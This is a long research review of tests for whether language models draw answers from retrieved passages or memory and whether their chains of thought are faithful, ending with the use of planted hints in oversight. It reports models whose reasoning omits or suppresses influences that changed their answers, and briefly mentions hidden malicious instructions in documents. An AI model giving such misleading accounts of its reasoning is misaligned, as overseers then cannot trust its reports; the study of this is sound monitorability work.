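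The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited passages about as often for answers from memory as for other answers, so a reader can infer almost nothing about an answer's source from a citation.

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the differences among the 3B, 7B and 14B models are less certain than the gap between them and the smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory more often than the 14B Qwen model, so size is not the only factor.

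### Methods compared on the same answers

The edited passages provide a label for each answer, "memory" or "passages". The researchers used these labels to compare methods that might detect the source without an edit:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with and without the passages, at the disputed number | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Making a similar comparison over the whole sentence (ConSens) | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
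| Leave-one-out | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Checking whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ContextCite | – | 0.507 (Qwen2.5-7B only) |

The best method in the table uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

**entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p**

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum is over all tokens. A small change in entropy when the passages are added suggests that the answer came from memory. Suppose that without any passages a model gives 1977 a probability of 0.9 and one other year 0.1, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. With the passages, the probability of 1977 rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, a change of 0.39. A model that hasn't memorized the year might start with eight equally likely candidates, or 3 bits of entropy, which the same passages would reduce by 2.92.

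Measuring this at the disputed number works better than averaging over a sentence, where most words carry no information about the source. But the researchers knew which number to examine because they had chosen it. When they instead scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Checking whether a passage supports the answer, the method that performed at chance level, is the standard way to verify citations. The researchers did this with an *entailment model*, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They argue that the check failed because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, since even a perfect check of support cannot show whether the model used a passage that supports its answer.

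However, it does not explain the result in this experiment, because the entailment model was given the edited passages. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited for them still contained the value in the answer. A good check should have marked nearly all of these answers as unsupported, but their average support score (0.329) was higher than that of the answers from the passages (0.214). The entailment model apparently did not detect that a number was wrong, perhaps because it also gives higher scores to true statements. Three other entailment models did little better. An improved model might work well on the edited passages and still be useless on the originals.

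### Why deletion asks a different question

Another explanation for the low scores of leave-one-out and ContextCite is that deleting a passage removes support for an answer without supporting any alternative, so a model that learned the answer in training can still give it. Changing the passage to support a different answer puts it in conflict with what the model learned.

Suppose that a model chooses the year with the most support, and that support from different sources adds up (the numbers are invented). A passage gives 4 points to whichever year it states. One model's memory gives 3 points to 1977, and another's gives 5:

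| | Model with weaker memory | Model with stronger memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage, stating 1977 | 1977 leads by 7 | 1977 leads by 9 |
| Passage deleted | 1977 leads by 3 | 1977 leads by 5 |
| Passage changed to 1952 | 1952 leads by 1 | 1977 leads by 1 |

Deletion lowers the support for 1977 by exactly 4 points in both models, and neither changes its answer. Substitution distinguishes the models because only the second model's memory is strong enough to outweigh the altered passage. Deletion therefore measures how much support a passage adds for an answer, while substitution tests whether the passage can override the other sources.

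Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed the method to predict how removing parts of the context would affect a response, and its score of 0.507 does not mean that it fails at that task. In their tests on such removals, it matched or beat several alternatives, including leave-one-out. It should work well when the response has only one possible source. In one test, they hid malicious instructions in documents. When these changed the response, the model had no other reason to respond as it did, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

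Cohen-Wang and colleagues also write that if a model answers from what it learned in training, context attribution would credit no part of the context. That may be true, but a low score doesn't prove that the model answered from training. A passage can also get a low score when the model took its answer from the passage but would have given the same answer without it.

Deleting a passage makes less difference once the model has learned its contents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* provides evidence of this from three models that were given further training on a set of cybersecurity documents. ContextCite and two other methods based on deletion tended to give passages less credit after the training than before.

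Attribution scores also did little to separate passages the models had trained on from passages they had not. The best method was right 52% of the time, where guessing would be right 50%. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because a model can use a passage in its input even if it trained on the same text, so a method that always identified the true source of an answer might also do badly on this test.

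Other tests of deletion methods use evidence that people have marked. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's predictions shift. They count the method as correct if the sentence with the largest effect is listed as evidence in the benchmark. Like the test of *Jevidence*, this shows whether the method finds relevant text, but it doesn't show whether the model used that text.

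### How the edit affects the result

Substitution also has problems, and *Cited but Unused* reports several. At first, the researchers edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If they changed the year to 2029 in the body of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", a model could still get 2016 from the title, and they would wrongly count that answer as coming from memory.

They discovered this when human checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. They then edited the titles too, and left out any question that contained the value. After these corrections, the measured rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark of questions with long lists of answers, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%, although the lower figure is based on only three cases.

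It is difficult to find every copy of a fact in a document, and replacing a number everywhere it appears may still leave clues to the original. For example, if a passage gives a person's year of birth and their age when a film came out, a model can work out the year of the film.

The size of the edit also matters:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B: answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: cases in which it noticed a conflict |
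|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

The original questions and passages were the same in every row. A later edit cannot change where the original answers came from, so the rates should have been about the same if the method measured only the source of those answers. But the rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than tripled, so the method at least partly measures how readily a model rejects a false date.

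The researchers accept this and write that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the quantity better. They think the smallest edits come closest to testing which source a model uses, since a model should be less likely to reject a year that is only slightly wrong. The rate also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. That is less of a problem for the method, because a different prompt could change which source a model uses.

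When the researchers changed the year of the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029 in the source, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The researchers had not planned for this kind of response. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the model gave the false value, stated the one from its memory and disputed the source. Qwen2.5-7B did this only once and Llama-3.1-8B five times.

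The main results count these cases as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting them as answers from memory would raise it to 47%. None of these choices is clearly right, since the model used both sources and reported both. Three people checked a sample of its answers and often disagreed with the labels for this reason. Their majority differed from the label in 20 cases. In 18 of these, the experiment attributed the answer to the passages and the majority attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

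### Which source wins and which source the model used

Even a perfect edit would leave the problem that arose with the two memos. Substitution shows which source prevails when the passage and the model's memory conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree.

In the example with points, the passage and memory both supported 1977 in both models before the edit, yet substitution would attribute the first model's answer to the passage and the second model's to memory. These labels correctly predict which source each model follows when the two conflict, but they are misleading about where the original answers came from.

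Substitution can also mislabel models that use only one source at a time. One model might read its answers from the passages but fall back on memory when a passage seems wrong. Substitution would count its original answer as coming from memory. Another might answer from memory, but check the passages and switch to their answer if it differs. Substitution would count its original answer as coming from the passages. Because the errors can go in either direction, the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often models answer from memory.

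Wallat and colleagues allow for the first kind of model in their account of a faithful citation. They write that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, for example by using other evidence or its memory. A citation can therefore be faithful even if the answer doesn't change. *Cited but Unused* also acknowledges that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited.

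Substitution could still identify the source if models handled agreement and conflict in the same way, as *Believing Is Seeing* suggests vision-language models do. The evidence from text is less encouraging. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads that seem to promote either the context or memory. These heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so it's risky to assume that removing the conflict altogether would make no difference.

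Whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory also depends on how well it knows the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when the context and memory compete, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowers the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%. A model might read every passage it receives and still seem to answer from memory more often on popular topics, because the edits contradict facts it knows better. This could also explain why larger models had higher rates in *Cited but Unused*. They probably remember more facts, which would make them less likely to accept false values, but this doesn't show that they ignore accurate passages more often.

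*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that changing a model's internal states, instead of its input, can change the answer without showing that the unedited model uses the same representation to choose between sources. The paper therefore swaps values that occur naturally in different prompts, which is a better test of what the model normally does. But it only swaps values between prompts in which the context and memory conflict.

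### Knowing an answer and using it

The best detector in *Cited but Unused* has a related weakness. It compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but nearly all the useful information comes from the run without them. For five of the six models, measurements from the run with the passages were no better than chance on their own. The researchers conclude that their detector measures what a model knew rather than what it used.

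They checked this by dividing Qwen2.5-7B's answers according to whether it could give the same value without any passages:

| | Counted as memory | Counted as passages | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages | 29 | 191 | 0.651 |
| Could not | 6 | 199 | 0.812 |
| All answers | 35 | 390 | 0.776 |

The detector does worst on answers the model already knew, which are the ones where people most need it. Much of its overall score may come from separating known answers from unknown ones. A simpler rule that guesses "memory" whenever the model could answer without passages would catch 29 of the 35 memory answers (83%) and correctly leave alone 199 of the 390 others (51%). The AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of these two shares, so this rule would score 0.67 without using any information about how the model produced its answer when it had the passages.

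The six memory answers in the second row are odd because the model had failed to give these values when it was shown no passages. Perhaps the passages helped it recall the facts, as the remaining pages may have helped GPT-6.1 Sol in the experiment with masked documents.

The results in the table also settle little about how the model produced its original answers. It might have read all 425 from the passages and turned to memory in 35 cases only after the edit. Or it might have answered from memory whenever it could, which would account for 226 of the 425 answers, or 53%, counting the 220 it knew and the six odd ones. The measured rate of 8.2% lies between these extremes, but the experiment does not rule out either one.

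Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, found a stronger internal signal, but it too concerns what was in the model's training data. They compared nine models' internal states with and without a document to infer whether the model had probably been trained on it. Their method had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text scored at most 0.60. They stress that this does not establish which source a particular answer came from. A model trained on a document may still take its answer from the copy in the prompt.

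Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. They object that tests based on such conflicts confuse where an answer comes from with how the model resolves a disagreement. They trained a probe on cases in which only one source was available. They removed a name from the passage if the model already knew it, so that the model had to recall it, and left the name in if the model didn't know it. The probe learned to use the model's internal states to tell these cases apart, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of up to 0.96.

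They then applied the probe to questions that the model could answer from either the passage or its memory, when the two agreed. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. This is some evidence that models mostly take answers from the passage even when they could answer from memory, which would make the low rates in *Cited but Unused* more plausible.

But nobody knows the true source of those answers, so we can't check the probe on them directly. In the probe's training data, the passage contained the answer in exactly the cases where the model had to read it rather than recall it, so the probe may have partly learned to detect whether the answer was in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage, and the probe's score fell to 0.724, well below its scores on ordinary passages. When both sources are available,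 the answer is always in the prompt, so some of the 87.1% may be answers that the model remembered.

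## Corrupted chains of thought

When a language model reasons step by step, each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next one and, eventually, for the answer. Researchers can ablate this reasoning text, called a chain of thought, much as they ablate a retrieved passage, by deleting or changing part of it and asking for the answer again. They usually want to know whether the chain is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

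Here is a short chain for an invented problem, in which three adults pay £8 each and two children pay £5 each:

1. Three adults pay 3 × 8 = 24.
2. Two children pay 2 × 5 = 10.
3. Together they pay 24 + 10 = 34.
4. The answer is 34.

Even in this chain, 24 appears in lines 1 and 3, and 34 appears in lines 3 and 4. The problem also stays in the prompt, so a model can work out the answer again. An experimenter can therefore delete any one line and still leave the model a way to reach 34.

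### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the tests that much later work builds on. They designed each test to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the model's chains averaged four sentences.

*Cutting the chain short* tests for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after settling on an answer. The researchers kept only the first few sentences of the chain and asked for the answer. If it matched the answer given with the full chain, they inferred that the model had settled on it before writing the missing sentences. The chain changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra questions, but to less than 10% of questions in three school science sets.

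*Inserting a mistake* tests for the same thing. A second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include an error, and the original model continued the chain from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. If a mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring its chain. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order on this test as on the first one.

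*Filler text* tests whether a chain helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise, so they inferred that extra computation alone does not explain why the chain helps.

*Paraphrasing* tests whether the exact wording of a chain of thought carries hidden information that is useful to the model. A language model reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit of the chain does not come from information hidden in its wording.

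Lanham and colleagues did not present any of these tests as conclusive evidence of faithfulness. In the first test, an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its chain. Without any chain, the model answered between 82% and 96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra questions. It may have used its chain for both subjects, and relied on what it already knew about science when the chain was cut. Lanham and colleagues also found that smaller models often seemed more faithful than larger ones. We would expect this if larger models can more often answer without a chain, whether or not they use the chain when they have one.

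Researchers later turned the filler test into a score for single chains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful only if the answer changes. This is a much more demanding use of the test than the original one, which was to explain a gain in accuracy over many questions. If the answer stays the same, that shows only that the model can answer that question without the chain.

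### The line that states the answer

A changed answer can be misleading too. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school maths problems and asked for the answers. In one third of each solution, Garcia swapped arithmetic operations and raised numbers by one. The solutions normally ended with a line such as "The answer is 34", and Garcia ran the test with and without it. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

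| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.76, from 0.97 to 0.21. Without the answer line, the same corruption lowered it by only 0.04. The large drop therefore mostly shows where the solution states its answer, rather than how much the model relies on the final steps. In the example with the tickets, the corruption would turn the last line into "The answer is 35", and the model would repeat 35.

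The pattern also appeared in competition maths, where a different model's accuracy fell from 69% to 6% with the answer line and from 54% to 51% without it. Garcia then tried artificial problems whose solutions define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer. Corrupting the first third of these solutions cut another small model's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

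In the column without the answer line, no third of the solution seems to matter much by itself, probably because the model can recover what it needs from the other lines. If line 3 of the ticket example is wrong and line 4 is missing, the model can still add 24 and 10. If line 1 is wrong, line 3 still contains the correct 24. The column therefore does not show that the model ignores the steps, and the model solved only 6% of the problems when it had no solution at all.

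To find out how much the steps matter together, an experimenter has to corrupt them together. Garcia did this in another experiment, which also varied whether the answer line was right:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

As Garcia emphasises, the answer line matters far more than the steps here, but the steps matter more than the left column suggests. Corrupting them lowers the score by 5 points when the answer line is right and by 38 points when it is wrong. A correct answer line hides most of the model's ability to use the steps, just as one memo hid the model's use of the other.

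### When the steps and the answer line disagree

The cell with correct steps and a wrong answer line is a substitution test, which Garcia repeated on more problems and models. On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it repeated the wrong answer from that line 63% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came before the question.

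Larger models were much less likely to follow the wrong line. In comparable tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia also reports a rate of 100% for the 7-billion model, but that test used a stronger wrong-answer line, so comparing that rate with the larger models' rates would exaggerate the effect of size. Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, so size is not the only factor.

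Even the largest model might still copy the line whenever the line agrees with the steps. But it didn't need the line, because it solved every problem when Garcia replaced the line with neutral text. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so these results may be weak evidence about today's leading models.

Garcia proposes three controls for studies of this kind:

1. Give the model the question alone. If it does about as well as with the chain, its resistance to corruption is uninformative.
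2. Record where the chain states its answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Garcia also recommends repeating the test without the answer line. Together, these precautions would catch the error in the first table but not redundancy among the steps, because any one third of a solution can be unnecessary when the other two are intact. Detecting that redundancy requires corrupting several parts at once.

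It is less clear how far the problem affects the original tests. Garcia presents the experiment with thirds as a replication of Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham's team did not use these maths problems, and their model rewrote the rest of the chain after each mistake. The problem is more likely to affect their truncation test, because the sample chain they print ends by naming the correct option, and truncation removes that sentence first. Some answers in algebra may therefore have changed because the chain lost its stated answer, rather than because it lost reasoning.

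### Writing a chain and reading one

In most of Garcia's experiments, the model reads a completed solution. The lines it needs when reading the solution may differ from those it needed when writing it. Someone adding up a bill on paper needs the intermediate sums, but can still read out the total when they are covered.

To study writing, Garcia let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer:

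| Steps written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 27% |
| Whole solution | 56% |

The model could rarely give the answer early, which is good evidence that it needed the steps. Some of the early failures may have happened because a request to answer halfway through a solution is unusual. A model with 7 billion parameters showed much the same gradual rise in how often it could give the answer.

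But when the smaller model read its own finished solutions with a wrong answer line at the end, it followed that line 69% of the time, about as often as it did with solutions it had not written. So a model may need lines 1 to 3 of the ticket example to write line 4, then need only line 4 to give its answer. In that case, an experimenter who corrupts line 1 of the finished chain will find no effect, but would be wrong to conclude that the model did not use that line.

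The 2023 test with inserted mistakes comes closer to testing what the model needs while writing, because the model continues from the mistake. If line 1 became "3 × 8 = 25", a model that used this line could write 25 + 10 = 35, or it could correct the error. An unchanged answer therefore still wouldn't show whether the model used the line.

### The case for decorative reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, draw a much stronger conclusion from unchanged answers. They took chains from 16 models on up to six tasks and removed one sentence at a time. They also showed the model each sentence without the others. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that produce the same answer by themselves. They combine the two:

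**score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)**

A score near 1 means that nearly every sentence is necessary and almost none is enough alone. Some of their results were:

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging whether reviews are positive | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5, maths | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, maths | 91.3% | 5.7% |
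| o4-mini, judging reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

They call reasoning *decorative* if the chain adds little accuracy and few of its steps are necessary, and *scaffolding* if the chain adds a lot of accuracy but few steps are individually necessary. Most of the models they tested produced decorative reasoning on at least some tasks. They attribute the high necessity of steps in o4-mini's and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

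The test leaves the original question in the prompt. A model that can see a review describing a film as "very, very slow" has little need for a sentence explaining that slowness is bad. GPT-5.4's result therefore shows that no single sentence was necessary when the model also had the review and the other sentences. The method also doesn't provide for removing the sentence that states the conclusion, so the model could copy it after most deletions.

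Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model with several routes to an answer would look decorative even if it really used them. They reply with a calculation. Suppose a model has k independent routes, each sufficient for the answer. Removing one step can disrupt at most one route in k, so they infer:

**necessity ≤ 1/k**

They argue that a necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a judgement as simple as whether a review is positive.

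This reply fails because disrupting a route does not necessarily change the answer. If there are two sufficient routes (k = 2) and we disrupt one, the other still produces the answer, so necessity is 0%. The two memos that gave a budget of 40 also had zero necessity, which does not imply that there were infinitely many memos.

The inequality is also an upper bound on the number of routes, not a lower bound. Rearranged, it becomes k ≤ 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at most 1,000 routes. There could be just two, and for GPT-5.4 an obvious second route is the review itself.

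Basu and Chakraborty provide better evidence by removing the whole chain. When they asked for the answer directly, Claude Opus was 5 points more accurate at judging reviews, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 1 point more accurate. These models did not need a chain for this task, but they may still have used the chain when they wrote one, so this result does not establish that the reasoning was decorative.

For Kimi-K2.5 on maths, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 94 points, although removing a single sentence almost never changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the chain helps through its structure rather than its content. But redundant content would produce the same result, as in the ticket example. Keeping the structure and making all the content wrong could distinguish these explanations. Garcia did roughly this with another model, and accuracy fell to 2%.

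Redundancy could also explain another of their findings. They wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. In three models they had classed as decorative, necessity rose from 3–18% with one cue to 28–35% with conflicting cues, which they take as a sign that conflict elicits genuine reasoning. But when a review has only one cue, every sentence in the chain is likely to repeat it. With conflicting cues, different sentences contain different evidence, so removing one is more likely to change the balance.

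Some of the high necessity figures are doubtful as well. When o4-mini received one sentence of its reasoning along with the review, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would have matched about half the time. Similarly, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on reviews when asked to answer directly with three different prompts, although guessing should score about 50%.

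Blank or unreadable replies are a more likely explanation for both results. A scoring program that counts such replies as changed answers will also inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty did find one serious problem of this kind, in which their program misread Claude Opus's answers about news topics. Correcting it reduced the measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

### Agreement with human readers

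Another way to evaluate these tests is to compare their results with human judgements. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts marked a chain as unfaithful if it seemed to justify a predetermined answer, or if its steps did not lead to the conclusion.

As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the reasoning that a chain is supposed to represent, so the experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps. These signs can be debatable. When one model was asked what "coma" originally stood for, its chain traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it did not stand for anything. The experts marked this chain as unfaithful because it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the steps seem fairly consistent.

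The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They tested four models on four sets of questions, for 16 combinations. Results from removing steps agreed with the experts less often than chance in eight of them. Results from inserting mistakes agreed more closely, with kappa above zero in 15 combinations and reaching 54 on algebra, the highest value. Shen and colleagues explain that such tests work only when they alter a step the answer depends on, and are unreliable when the reasoning is redundant.

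A language model that read each chain and judged its faithfulness usually agreed with the experts more closely. On the logic and algebra questions, its kappa was between 30 and 67. But the model and the experts judged the same text by similar criteria, so their agreement does not show that either could detect the process that produced the answer.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined one of the benchmark's step-removal scores in more detail. For a chain with T steps, the score is:

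**score = (1/T) × Σ | P(answer given the full chain) − P(answer given the chain without step i) |**

Here P is the probability the model gives its original answer, and the sum is over all the steps. Suppose a chain has four steps and the original answer has a probability of 0.9. If removing one step lowers it to 0.7, removing another lowers it to 0.5, and removing either of the others has no effect, the score is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.15.

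A higher score is supposed to indicate a more faithful chain, but across 633 chains from two models, those that the experts judged faithful tended to have lower scores (AUROC 0.349). The AUROC was 0.333 for correct answers alone and 0.470, close to chance, for wrong answers. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for chains the experts judged faithful and 0.405 for those they judged post hoc.

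Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again when a step is missing. A model that only constructed a justification for an answer may be unable to recover, so its answer changes more easily. If this is right, models score worse for being able to do the task, and many of the steps that Basu and Chakraborty's method counts as unnecessary come from problems the models understood well.

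The experts' labels are a weak standard, partly because the experts probably knew whether each answer was correct. About 69% of the chains they marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. Labeling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, and no perturbation score exceeded that. Correctness cannot explain the reversal among chains with correct answers, though, because it does not vary within that group.

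The researchers also repeated the test on chains that models wrote after receiving a planted hint, where the labels did not depend on human judgement. The AUROC was again below 0.5, at 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. They acknowledge that this result is not fully independent support. The chains they counted as genuine came from problems the model could solve without a hint, so we would expect those answers to survive the removal of a step.

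These findings suggest a risk in another of Basu and Chakraborty's proposals, to reward a model during training whenever removing a reasoning step changes its answer. A model could earn this reward by using its reasoning better, or by becoming worse at recovering when a step is missing.

### Corruption that raises confidence

Sometimes corrupting a chain makes a model more confident of the right answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how far the correct answer's logit was ahead of the best alternative. With L for this lead, their measure is:

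**confidence lost = 100 × (L with the original chain − L with the corrupted chain) / |L with the original chain|**

On a set of logic problems, the average loss was 84.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.6% for a DeepSeek model. For Gemma-2-9B it was −52.5%, although Gemma answered 99% of the problems correctly. A loss of −52.5% means that the lead grew after the corruption, for example from 4 with the original chain to 6.1 with the corrupted one.

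If Gemma had ignored its chain, corrupting it would have had no effect. A change of this size shows that the chain influenced the model, apparently by making it less confident of the correct answer. A part can matter to a system while working against the measured result, as with the brain lesions that restored a lost ability. This counts against the conclusion of Ye and colleagues, who call the result "anti-faithful" and the chain a rationalisation that did not drive Gemma's answer.

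It is also unclear whether the corruption caused the change. Each time the researchers corrupted a step, they also deleted every step after it. Gemma may have become more confident because the chain was shorter, or because the deleted steps had raised doubts. Cutting the chain at the same place without corrupting it would help to separate the effects of deletion and corruption. The deletions also complicate the positive results. On maths problems, Llama and the DeepSeek model lost more than 96% of their lead, but any line stating the answer would have been deleted with the later steps.

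Garcia traced a similar effect to the replacement text. In one version of the experiment, the sentence "Let me verify this computation" replaced the answer line. For some reason, this led a 7-billion-parameter model to put a minus sign before 94 out of 100 answers, which left its accuracy at 6%. Corrupting the last third of the solution raised accuracy to 16%, apparently because it disrupted the new sentence. With a more neutral replacement, accuracy was 27% before the corruption and 39% after it. Replacement text can distort the result of a removal, just as a black square can when it covers part of an image.

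### Positive and null results

If a model's answer changes after an experimenter corrupts a passage in its chain of thought, the passage affected the answer in that test, so the model does not ignore its chain entirely. The change is not by itself evidence that the model used the reasoning in the passage. The passage may have contained the stated answer, or the corruption may have made it so strange that it confused the model.

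The evidence is stronger if the new answer is the one the corruption implies. Suppose we change line 1 of the ticket example to "3 × 8 = 27" and let the model write the rest. If it answers 37, it has almost certainly carried the 27 forward. If it answers 12, the mistake may only have disrupted the model's reasoning. Recording the answers themselves, and not just whether they changed, requires no extra runs.

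If corrupting a passage in the chain doesn't change the answer, the model did not need that passage in its original form, given the question and the rest of the chain. Corrupting all the steps and the answer line together can show whether the model needed any of them to answer from a finished chain. If the answer still doesn't change, the model can probably solve the problem from the question alone, though it may have worked out its original answer line by line in the chain.

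## Using removal tests in oversight

People who oversee AI systems have to decide whether to accept an answer, ask a person to check it or withdraw the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working properly. Monitoring a system does not always require knowing how it works inside. A bank that wants to know whether surnames affect a model's loan decisions can change the surnames and compare the decisions. A removal test is enough when it establishes the claim that the overseer's decision depends on.

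### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. An experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed A" and asks again. If the answer changes to A, the experimenter reads the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the professor.

The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint was necessary for the answer A on that question. Establishing item necessity is enough for this test. If the model argues for A from chemistry and never mentions the professor, its reasoning omits something that changed the answer. The model may have started from A and worked backwards, or the hint may have tipped a close decision between A and C. The reasoning is a misleading explanation of the answer in either case, so the overseer doesn't need to know which happened.

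The argument assumes that the answer would not have changed anyway. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs, it switched between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions. If hints seem to move 20% of answers to the hinted option, but 1% would have moved there if the experimenter had simply asked again, then about one in 20 of the counted cases is due to chance.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reduced this problem by using settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable. It tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs (29%). In those runs, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found acknowledgement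 rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates depend heavily on the type of hint. The models in Young's study acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So an overseer can't assume that a model that discloses one kind of influence will disclose another.

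Disclosure is also harder to judge than influence. A reader must decide whether "The professor suggests A, but let me check" acknowledges that the hint affected the answer. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall disclosure rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06). A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little.

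In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and systematically suppress it in their output. The counts do not establish this mechanism, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves most of it out. But they show that someone who reads only final answers will miss most of the disclosures.

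None of these rates covers hints that agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway, since removing such a hint changes nothing.

Planted hints also have to suit the task, so Jia and colleagues looked for more general measures. One of them blocks the answer from drawing on the reasoning and measures how far the answer's probabilities shift:

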